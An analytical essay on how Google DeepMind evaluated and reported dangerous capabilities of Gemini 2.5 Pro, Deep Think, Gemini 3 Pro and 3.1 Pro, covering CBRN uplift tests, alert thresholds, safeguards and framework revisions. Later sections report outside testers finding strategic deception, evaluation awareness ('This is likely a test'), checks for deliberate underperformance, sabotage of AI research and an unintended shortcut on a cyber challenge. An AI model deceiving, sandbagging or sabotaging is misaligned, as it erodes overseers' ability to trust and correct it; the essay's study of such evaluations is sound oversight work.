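Google explained that the multiple-choice questions test information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" to help someone cause severe harm. If a model cannot answer them, it lacks something an attacker would need, and Google can rule the capability out. A high score leaves the question open, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to guide an amateur through the work. The reasoning is valid, but as scores rose from one Gemini generation to the next, Google could no longer use it to support its conclusion.

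It is hard to judge how much value the six question sets had lost by spring 2025, because Google did not state a rule-out criterion, the score below which it would treat the model as lacking the knowledge. Google seems to have given the sets little weight by then, since its summary based the verdict on the qualitative assessment.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, found the same asymmetry across the industry. They wrote that poor scores on such benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that good scores are highly ambiguous. They counted four of Google DeepMind's five biorisk evaluations as benchmarks, or 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for OpenAI and 40 per cent for Anthropic. Most of the evaluations Google published could therefore no longer support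 its conclusion once scores were high, though the percentage does not show how heavily Google weighed each one.

Ho and Berg also doubted that most of the benchmarks come close to measuring the threat. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz, possibly because its designers wanted a tool for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. In one LAB-Bench set, the model has to find errors that the designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. By June 2025, they considered both benchmarks largely saturated, meaning leading models scored too high to be distinguished by these tests. They thought the virology test was much more informative because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find online.

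### The missing comparison with experts

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. In his June review for AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that this left it unclear whether Google believed the model was weaker than a human expert or believed it was safe even if it was stronger, and each claim would need different evidence.

Readers could have found part of the missing comparison elsewhere. VMQA is an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, whose final version Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. In a TIME article that month, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow reported that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. Google declined to comment to TIME. In its 9 May card, Google cited the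 paper by Götting and colleagues in a footnote but left out the experts' score.

The VMQA result in Google's card can't be fairly compared with the experts' 22.1 per cent. Google used an earlier set of questions and asked the model to pick the one correct answer, whereas the experts had to identify every correct statement in a list, which is harder. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, both scored 59 per cent when they had to choose a single answer, but 35 and 44 per cent in the harder format, so the easier version had hidden o3's progress. The 37.6 per cent that TIME reported for Gemini is a better comparison with the experts' score.

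In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added expert scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six sets, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. They acknowledged that the formats did not match on the virology set. Even without that set, the model scored higher than the experts on at least two of the remaining five and was not clearly behind on any.

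Reed and colleagues describe a score below expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer scored below that level, so Google had to hold that a model can match experts on these tests and still be safe. Other companies faced a similar choice. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Ho and Berg, who regard the three companies' danger levels as similar, thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. They did not judge Gemini separately, but their reasoning favours taking precautions when results are ambiguous.

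Two trials published in 2026 help to explain why the result was ambiguous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to more than 17. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent with ordinary internet access, but AI made no significant difference on a set of long-form virology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where participants who used AI models more did not perform better. AI users lost confidence in the models' helpfulness over the weeks of the trial. The paper suggests that benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench may miss some of the difficulty of real laboratory work, since experts wrote the questions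 in technical language that novices would not use.

The laboratory trial supports Google's premise that knowledge alone is not enough. So does an older argument, discussed by Ho and Berg, that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill and well-equipped facilities, which a chatbot cannot supply. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests hardly measure either obstacle, but reply that many people already have access to laboratories and that not all practical knowledge is physical. Google did not make the older argument in any detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the trials came too late for it to cite.

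### "Consistently or completely"

Because the multiple-choice scores could not rule out the capability, Google's internal case depended on the experts' grading of the open-ended answers, and it published almost nothing about that grading. It did not disclose the number of questions or experts, the grading scale, the share of answers the experts found actionable, or the fields those answers were in. Google also did not explain in its account of the tests whether the model was free to refuse, although a refusal could look like a lack of ability.

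The criterion requires consistency, but Google did not indicate how reliable a model would have to be. The requirement itself is reasonable. An amateur in a laboratory often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one without trying it, so an unreliable adviser is much less useful. In the cyber tests, by contrast, Google counted a single success in as many as 50 attempts, because a captured flag proves that the attempt worked.

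The word "completely" is harder to reconcile with the CCL, which requires only a substantial increase in an actor's ability. In a hypothetical attack with three bottleneck stages, an amateur with a 10 per cent chance of success at each stage would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a model raised the chance at just one stage to 50 per cent, the total would rise to 5 in 1,000, making the attack five times as likely to succeed even though the model gave no help with the other two stages. Whether a fivefold increase from such a low base is "substantial" is a matter of judgement, and Google did not explain how it would decide.

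Google's explanation also addresses only the CCL, not the alert threshold, at which a model would be expected to help with some stages some of the time. Google described roughly that kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Pro but found, without giving a reason, that the model had not reached the threshold. In August, Google described the open-ended answers of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in almost the same words but placed that model at the threshold.

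The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared AI companies in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It rated Google's reporting on cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive alignment as highly detailed, but its CBRN reporting as only moderately detailed. Google's CBRN section was about three pages long, compared with 16 pages in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The institute credited Google with some human baselines, although the CBRN results in the May card compare Gemini only with other Gemini models.

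Reed and colleagues scored the reports in more detail using a standard called STREAM. For any one CBRN test, Google fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI's o3 and 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4. Google did better than both rivals on one point, publishing labelled confidence intervals for its virology result. None of the three companies said what results would have changed its conclusion. The scores need some caution because STREAM appeared after all three reports, so no company could have followed it. It also covers only benchmarks, so the reviewers did not score the open-ended test on which Google's verdict depends.

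The reviewers accepted that a company may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole instead of setting rigid thresholds. They proposed that it publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which it could revise later. If details might help an attacker, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the standard, recommends that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. Google could have used this procedure for the open-ended questions themselves, but would hardly have needed it for the number of questions or graders.

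### What outside testers found

The best published evidence for Google's conclusion comes from an external red team described in the company's June report, *Gemini 2.5*. Specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played malicious actors in a scenario with limited time and resources. They questioned the model and drew up a plan, which graders marked for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model often gave accurate information about experiments and problem solving, but the testers found its steps too general to enable an attacker.

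This exercise is closer to the danger described in the CCL than any multiple-choice test, because it covers a whole plan and its practical obstacles. However, Google did not mention a comparison group that planned without the model, so the exercise shows how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them. A separate outside group tested radiological and nuclear risks, first with single questions across the field and then with longer conversations on the most sensitive topics. It judged the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. Google acknowledged that this group did not measure uplift.

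The outside testers could turn the safety filters off only as far as other users of Google's AI Studio could. Google summarised their CBRN findings in a few sentences without scores. The summary is more reassuring than Google's own results, in which experts found some answers potentially actionable. The two groups may have asked different questions or applied different standards, and Google did not try to reconcile their findings.

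Nearly all the evidence on chemical weapons comes from the outside red team. Google acknowledged that it did not run its own open-ended chemistry questions, and in its results tables it credited the model with detailed knowledge only of the "biological, radiological and nuclear domains". The May card included only internal tests, so readers had just one chemistry result, an increased score on a multiple-choice set. Google nevertheless gave a single verdict, "CCL not reached", for all four domains.

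## The early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, about six weeks after the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google launched a variant called Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It reported that the new model had reached the alert threshold for the critical capability level (CCL) CBRN uplift 1. No earlier Gemini model had reached that threshold. Google could not say whether Deep Think had reached the CCL itself, and launched the model with additional safeguards.

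### A new round of tests

Deep Think pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google trained it further on problems that take many steps to solve, using new reinforcement learning techniques, which reward a model for good results. Google reported that Deep Think scored 34.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, up from 21.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the score rose from 31.6 to 60.7 per cent, enough for a bronze medal. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* (2025), Google offered the model in its Gemini app to AI Ultra subscribers, who could make a limited number of requests a day.

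Because of these "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models, Google ran the full set of evaluations again instead of relying on the June results to clear the new model. The tested version had a slightly different prompt from the released one and handled long answers differently, but Google did not think these differences affected its assessment.

Google concluded that the model had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1. In the results table, it wrote that it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached this CCL, while every other entry in the column reads "CCL not reached". Elsewhere in the card, Google made the stronger statement that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the CCL.

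Press coverage sometimes confused the alert threshold with the critical capability level (CCL). The Decoder reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold and could therefore significantly help poorly resourced actors develop weapons of mass destruction. Google was sure that the model had reached the alert threshold but unsure whether it had reached the CCL, whose definition includes significant help of that kind.

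Version 2.0 of the framework has no category for a model that might be at a CCL. Google DeepMind described one in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, after allowing a margin for the limits of its tests and threat models, it labels the model as possibly at that level and applies mitigations. Google had in effect already followed this rule in August.

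### What drove the finding

Google based the verdict mainly on a test that it had not reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight internal and seven external experts examined specific attack scenarios that covered everything a poorly resourced actor would need to carry out an attack. Google chose the scenarios based on early signs from its regular tests and the model's current performance. It then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help and how much time the attacker would save.

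The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with searching the web. Google cited this assessment and the model's general capabilities as the main reason for concluding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

This evidence is closer to the CCL, which also concerns added ability, than anything Google had published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The survey produced numbers, or at least answers that Google could have summarised as numbers, but Google published none of them. Readers do not know the median estimate, the range, the time saved, or whether the external experts were more worried than Google's own staff.

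The disagreement about the starting point matters because the same multiple can imply very different amounts of added risk. Suppose that one expert gives an unaided attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and another a 1 in 1,000 chance, and that both think the model triples it. The first expects an extra 2 successes in 100,000 attempts and the second an extra 200. Whether the increase is "substantial" depends on whether Google judged it by the multiple or by the added risk, which Google did not explain.

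Google withheld its threat models to prevent misuse. That is a good reason not to name the scenarios or the steps at which the model helped, but a weaker reason to withhold a summary of 15 estimates, which would tell an attacker little beyond what Google had already disclosed. Google also did not say which of the four kinds of weapon caused the alert.

The other evidence was mixed. Deep Think outscored the best earlier Gemini model on all the multiple-choice sets. Outside testers had not finished their work when Google launched the model. Their interim results showed better planning and "sometimes actionable technical capability", but also inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors make the model less useful to amateurs, the people the CCL concerns. In earlier rounds, the testers had generally found that Gemini models did not turn knowledge into complete, error-free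 protocols. Google added that a real attack is difficult and prone to failure because it requires restricted materials and tools as well as specialised skills.

Google ran the capability tests without the new mitigations, so those safeguards did not lower the scores.

### Safeguards in place of a low score

Until August, Google's case for releasing its models rested on the claim that they lacked the dangerous abilities. For CBRN uplift 1 it could no longer make that claim with confidence, so it had to argue that the model was safe even if it had the ability. Google listed these measures:

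- Interventions in the model and in the software around it are meant to stop answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack. Google can update them quickly when it discovers a new kind of misuse, and limits on the number of requests make it harder to extract information bit by bit.
- An automated system reviews usage after the fact and flags possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, then check what it has flagged.
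- After that check, Google may disable the accounts of people responsible for the worst misuse.
- Specialists try to draw dangerous answers out of the model, and other testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards.
- Google's protection against theft of the model's weights already met the recommended RAND security level 2.

The monitoring is slower than a filter that blocks an answer immediately, so an attacker may receive some dangerous answers before anyone notices. Google replies that making such a weapon takes a long time and many interactions with the model, which gives it many chances to catch an attacker. This argument is stronger the more exchanges an attack takes. If the system had a 5 per cent chance of flagging each suspicious exchange, independently of the others, it would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of flagging an attacker at least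 once in 50 exchanges, but only about a 23 per cent chance in five. An attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts or disguise them as ordinary research. Google published neither a detection rate nor an estimate of how many exchanges an attack would take.

Google combined these measures and the red-teaming results in a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. This went beyond version 2.0 of the framework, which requires a safety case only for models that have reached a CCL. Even for those models, it requires the review only before general availability, and a subscription service with a daily limit might not count as generally available.

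But Google did not publish the safety case, even in outline. The framework calls for an "assessable" argument, but the only people known to have assessed this one belong to a Google council. Google wrote that the council had "reviewed" the safety case, but did not report what it concluded or whether it had set any conditions. The council makes Google DeepMind's release decisions, so it presumably found the argument adequate.

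Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) centred his criticism on this shift in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Writing on 27 August, he noted that within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to acknowledge that their strongest models might help extremists create biological weapons. Their safety claims now depended on preventing misuse through their own services and preventing theft of the model weights.

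On misuse, he thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that these were robust, though not a complete safety case. He found "almost no information" in Google's card. Google had not even said that it used classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers, let alone how well they worked. Secrecy is a weaker defence for Google because two competitors had published evidence that the same kind of safeguard was robust.

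In the November report, Google DeepMind wrote that its interventions are meant to block answers that give concrete help with an attack, while allowing general information of the kind found in textbooks. It said that testers continually try to break the safeguards, but it did not report the results or how often the safeguards succeed.

Stein-Perlman found Google's claim to have reached security level 2 against theft "totally credible", but he thought current models needed level 3 because criminals could steal the weights and publish them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also judged level 2 insufficient in *AI 128 four hours until probably not the apocalypse* (2025), but did not give reasons.

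Google justifies security level 2 by arguing that the CCL concerns poorly resourced actors, who are unlikely to be able to steal the weights themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that a leak could be highly damaging. The disagreement is therefore about whether a more capable thief would sell, publish or carelessly store the weights, letting these actors obtain them. Google does not address that route in its explanation of the security level. Stein-Perlman thought that such a leak of current models would increase biological risk only "somewhat", and was more concerned about what the same security standard would mean for later models.

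### From "not reached" to "cannot rule out"

The warning system worked in several respects. Google recognised that Deep Think might be an unusual advance, tested it again, found a warning sign and added safeguards. It disclosed all of this when it launched the model, although the framework did not require it to publish anything about an alert. In spring, by contrast, it had taken almost five weeks to publish its first CCL results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

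The problem is how Google explained the different verdicts on two related models. The table compares the evidence it published in June and August.

| Evidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Higher scores than any earlier Gemini model on all six sets | Higher scores than any earlier Gemini model on all six sets |
| Google's open-ended questions | Some answers "technically precise and potentially actionable" | Some answers "more technically precise, potentially actionable and practically realistic" |
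| Progress through the key bottleneck steps | Not consistent or complete | Not consistent or complete |
| Google's expert study of attack scenarios | None reported | "Substantial uplift" in some parts |
| Outside testing | Steps too general to enable an attacker | Sometimes actionable, but with errors; testing unfinished |
| Alert threshold | Not reached | Reached |
| CCL | Not reached | Undecided |

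Google described the models' open-ended answers almost identically in June and August. In June, it ruled out the CCL because the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks. In August, it reported the same limitation for Deep Think but no longer treated it as enough to rule out the CCL, and it did not explain the change.

The expert study probably accounts for the difference, which has two possible explanations that may both be true. Deep Think may have been more dangerous than Gemini 2.5 Pro, as its higher benchmark scores suggest. Or the study may have revealed an ability that the earlier tests had missed and that Gemini 2.5 Pro already had, at least in part. Google wrote that its "evolving evaluations process" had improved its ability to identify uplift. Separating these explanations would require putting both models through the same study, and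 Google reported no such comparison. If the second explanation is even partly right, the June finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the alert threshold is less reliable than it seemed.

In June, Google concluded in *Gemini 2.5* that, except for cyber uplift, models developed before its next regular tests were "unlikely to reach CCLs". But about six weeks later, it could not say whether a model from the same family had reached one.

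This does not refute the forecast, since "unlikely" allows for exceptions and Google later decided that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. But an alert threshold is supposed to give Google time to prepare before a model reaches the CCL. For CBRN it gave no time, because the first model to pass the threshold was also the first that Google could not place below the CCL. Either the model had crossed much of the safety buffer in one step, or the buffer was narrower than the uncertainty in Google's tests. In cybersecurity, Google had been able to report the alert together with a finding that the CCL was "not reached".

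Google has a good reply to part of this criticism. It wrote in the June report that it tests at regular intervals and also when it expects or sees "exceptional capability progress". The forecast was never meant to be its only protection, and Google tested the exceptional model instead of relying on the forecast. A sudden gain also does not contradict the assumption of approximate continuity, because that assumption concerns progress relative to inputs, and Deep Think uses more computing power for each answer and had received additional training.

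The reply makes the system depend heavily on Google's judgement of which models are exceptional. Version 2.0 sets no measurable trigger, such as a rise in benchmark scores or computing power. The June report also did not warn readers that an exception might be close, although Google had already shown an earlier version of Deep Think at its I/O developer conference in May.

In early 2026 Google gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a major upgrade, which raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam to 48.4 per cent, but published no safety results with it. Mowshowitz recounts in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) that Google did not consider the upgrade to trigger the framework's requirements, but said it had done extra safety tests and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz called the delay and the claim that tests were not required "unacceptable". The results that followed suggested that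 the upgraded model was no more dangerous than the standard model once the added cost of running it was taken into account. Google had tested both versions of Deep Think, but it published the results at launch only for the Gemini 2.5 version, in August 2025.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the 2026 release. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computing power someone uses for each answer, and that anyone can build software that makes an ordinary model think for longer. He concluded that companies should test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing power, rather than wait for a product that packages this ability. Mowshowitz replied that if Google's set-up was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested the ordinary model in the same way from the start, and that if it was better, it needed its own tests.

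Brown's argument, applied to Gemini 2.5, suggests that skilled users of 2.5 Pro could have obtained some of Deep Think's ability in June, when Google was still reporting that 2.5 Pro had not reached the alert threshold. It is unclear how much they could have obtained, because Deep Think also had training that 2.5 Pro lacked and that outsiders could not reproduce with better software.

Mowshowitz reacted mildly to the August launch. He did not think Deep Think was a major advance on OpenAI's o3-pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and would have been surprised if it had posed a new kind of danger. This comparison is less reassuring for CBRN than for other risks, since Anthropic could not rule out similar abilities in Opus 4 and had released it with stronger safeguards. His main objection was that Google had launched the model before outside testing for deceptive alignment was complete. He accepted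 that this was probably harmless in practice, but wanted companies always to finish their assessments before release. Outside groups had not finished their CBRN tests either. Google changed the order for the next version, announcing in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025) that safety testers would get Gemini 3 Deep Think before subscribers.

### The final determination

Google DeepMind gave its answer in November 2025, more than three months after the launch, in its safety report on a different model, Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met." It did not describe the analysis or say when it was finished, who carried it out or whether the outside testers agreed.

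It also did not state which definition of the CCL it had used. Google had replaced version 2.0 of the framework in September, between the warning and the answer, and Google DeepMind said the new version "sharpened" the definitions to pick out the most critical threats. The old CBRN level applied to models that could substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers actors with low to medium resources, a wider group, but requires uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could meet the old definition and miss the new one if it made an attack much easier but still very unlikely.

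The wording of the November report suggests that Google used the old definition, because the phrase "under the updated FSF" appears only in the next sentence, which is about Gemini 3 Pro. If so, the answer settles the question Google left open in August. If Google used the new definition, it answered a different question.

The change of definition affected the assessment of the next model. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had passed, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on a set of biology questions. Google described the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. Experts again tested the model on attack scenarios, and this time found "minimal uplift" compared with the web, mostly time saved. In August, Google had surveyed its experts on two quantities,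 one of which was time saved. In November, it judged that time savings were not enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

There are respectable reasons for such a change. Google was trying to measure expected harm, which is what ultimately matters, and it had better evidence about laboratory work. It cited preliminary results from an independent randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not report the findings. It also acknowledged that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain.

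Mowshowitz, reviewing the report in *Gemini 3* (2025), did not think that Gemini 3 Pro posed a severe danger either, but he was troubled that a stronger model no longer triggered the early warning after Google had recalibrated it. He thought Google was now relying on models to lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work, and had no good plan for noticing when a model acquired it. In his view, Google was assuming that this ability would emerge gradually and show up in its tests. This applies the continuity assumption to the ability that is hardest to test.

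Google has since maintained that no model has reached the level. In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that evaluations throughout development showed the critical threshold had not yet been reached. She said that if Google found a model reaching a CCL without appropriate mitigations in place, "we would not be launching".

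## What Google promised to report and what it published

In April 2025, while critics were waiting for safety results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google made several promises about what it would publish. On 2 April, a spokesperson said model cards and a report with additional safety information were "forthcoming" (Fortune, 2025). In the 16 April model card, Google promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". It later told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family.

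Google kept the promises that were definite enough to check. It published its first dangerous-capability results later in April and *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on the family, in June. Nobody can check whether it kept to "regular cadences", because it never named an interval. Google dropped the sentence containing that phrase from the 9 May card. Part of the sentence was out of date because the card contained the results for each critical capability level (CCL), but the rest was Google's only statement that such reports would continue.

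Google has since tied its reports to model launches instead of a schedule. It published results for Deep Think in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro in November, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google did not mention thresholds in its April promises, so it could keep them all without answering its critics' main objection.

### Version 3.0 of the framework

On 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the Deep Think launch, Google DeepMind replaced the rules it had applied to Gemini 2.5 with version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0 changed almost every Critical Capability Level, and version 3.1 changed some of them again on 17 April 2026.

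| Risk | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Makes poorly resourced actors substantially more able to cause mass casualties | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale | Same, with a lower "tracked" level added |
| Cyberattack | Two levels: automation of attacks on weak targets, and high-impact attacks at a tenth of the cost | One level: enough uplift in high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale | Same |
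| Harmful manipulation | No level | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | Same |
| Faster AI research | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, for example to twice the earlier pace | Has been used to speed up AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than before | Same |
| Automated AI research | Can do the whole of AI research and development | Can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | Same |
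| Undermining human control | Two levels | The same two levels, for illustration only | First level becomes a "tracked" level; second level dropped |

Version 2.0 had contained two figures that outsiders could use to roughly test a verdict: a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack and a doubled pace of AI research. Google removed both. In its announcement, Google DeepMind explained that it wanted to address risks in proportion to their severity and single out the threats that need the strictest governance. That is a fair aim, because a model could make an attack ten times cheaper and still cause little extra harm if hardly anyone wanted to carry it out. But expected harm is harder to estimate than cost, and Google has published no estimate of it for any scenario.

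Under version 2.0, a model reached the CCL for faster AI research if it could speed up AI development, but under version 3.0 it must already have done so. Google can therefore confirm that a model has reached this level only after the acceleration that could enable harm has happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold.

Google changed that threshold too. Google DeepMind said in version 3.0 that it may base alert thresholds for AI research on information about its own progress instead of test scores. It reasons that it needs cautious tests for biological risks because attackers may try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help out of a model, but that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google itself. Google reported no evidence about its own researchers' output for the Gemini 2.5 verdicts, and the change addresses that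 objection. It also makes the verdict harder for outsiders to check, because they can run RE-Bench but can't see Google's internal productivity data.

Version 3.0 also stated for the first time, in one place, when Google accepts a risk. If a model has reached no CCL, Google accepts the risk of developing and releasing it. If the model has reached a misuse CCL, Google may still accept the risk when safeguards have reduced it to "an appropriate level" and the model's weights are adequately protected. Google may also consider what rival models offer, because its own release adds little risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards. This is correct as an estimate of the added risk, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the standard for others.

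Applying these criteria still requires judgment, and Google acknowledged that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. This is consistent with how it handled Gemini 2.5. Version 3.0 does not commit Google to describing what evidence would lead its experts to the opposite conclusion.

Version 3.0 was clearly stricter in one respect, because it closed the gap for public releases labelled "Experimental" or "Preview". Google now assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and releases a model that has reached a misuse CCL only after the review. Google did not add a matching duty to publish, and its limited pledge to inform governments stayed the same.

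### The Gemini 3 Pro report

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published two documents on it that month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, meaning details of the training data, distribution and intended uses. Google put the evidence on severe risks in a separate 25-page report, its first devoted to the framework.

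That report is much more informative than the Gemini 2.5 cards, especially on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts for each model, described the tools and added web search, which it had withheld from models in earlier tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6, even though Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts at each challenge (75 versus 100). Gemini 3 Pro's longer runs and better tools may explain part of the difference, and Google warned that the comparison was not strict. Google also disclosed that Gemini 3 Pro had solved two of the 11 by an unintended shortcut. Its experts counted them because they judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way.

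Google also gave a more specific reason for ruling out the cyber CCL than it had for Gemini 2.5. The model had failed all 13 challenges in a new set, each a complete attack in several stages. This result is much easier to interpret than "still struggles with many", but the sample is small. If the 13 are treated as a random draw from similar attacks, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20 per cent. Google called the result preliminary and did not state how many successes would have changed its verdict. It hoped to report more on the new set later, but gave no figures for it in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card three months afterwards.

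OpenAI had already reported on tests of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison recorded five end-to-end scenarios in OpenAI's system card and an outside assessment by Pattern Labs, the company that supplied Google's own challenges. Google described its outside testers' findings in every domain but did not name the testers. The only outside organisations it linked to a result were Panoplia Laboratories, which ran the laboratory trial with novices, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body co-founded by Google, which coordinated the trial and helped pay for it. Google's launch post for Gemini 3 named the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but readers cannot match them to the findings in the report.

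The outside testers worked earlier than they had in spring 2025, on a version close to the final one, and Google wrote that their findings informed its decision on the CCLs. One group of testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades, although it found the answers too incomplete to give significant uplift. Another found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour, but that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness.

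Google also looked for deliberate underperformance, which Barrett and colleagues thought it had not ruled out for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found none, but in several transcripts the model's reasoning identified its environment as artificial. One included the line "This is likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". The search depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing. Google found that 99.98 per cent of the transcripts it checked were comprehensible and 99.85 per cent were informative about the answer. It said that, with minor exceptions, it rewarded the model's reasoning in training only for being short.

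### Results for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in February, the same month as the model. It has nine pages, two or three of them on severe risks, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. Neither document gives the value of any alert threshold.

| Domain | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro |
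|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | "Accurate and occasionally actionable"; below alert threshold | "Highly accurate and actionable"; below alert threshold | Time saved for trained users, little or no help for others |
| Cyberattack | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks; alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Better than Gemini 3 Pro, no scores; alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Faster than people on some tasks, weaker on hard ones |
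| Harmful manipulation | No significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro; below alert threshold | Best odds ratio 3.6, same as Gemini 3 Pro; below alert threshold | Low rate of overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts |
| AI research | RE-Bench average 1.04; below alert threshold | RE-Bench average 1.27; below alert threshold | Better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, but not consistently |
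| Undermining human control | 3 of 11 situational awareness and 1 of 4 stealth challenges; CCL not reached | Three more awareness challenges solved almost every time; below alert threshold | Some strategic deception in limited circumstances |

The February card reports no outside testing for severe risks, which is a step back from the November report and from the Deep Think card, in which Google at least described interim outside results. As in April 2025, Google gives its content-safety test scores only as changes from an earlier model.

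Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the human solution's 94. Google still placed the model below its alert threshold, so the threshold must be above 1.27. If Google has not moved it since 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, at 0.96, was at least 0.31 below it, and the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.73, was at least 0.54 below. Both would then have been well below the threshold, which Google could have shown in 2025 by publishing its value.

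That conclusion depends on the threshold not having changed, which Google has not confirmed. Version 3.0 took effect between the two sets of results and allowed Google to set AI research thresholds on a new basis. In November Google described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially below" the threshold, and in February it described Gemini 3.1 Pro only as "beneath" it. The gap has evidently shrunk, but readers cannot tell how much remains.

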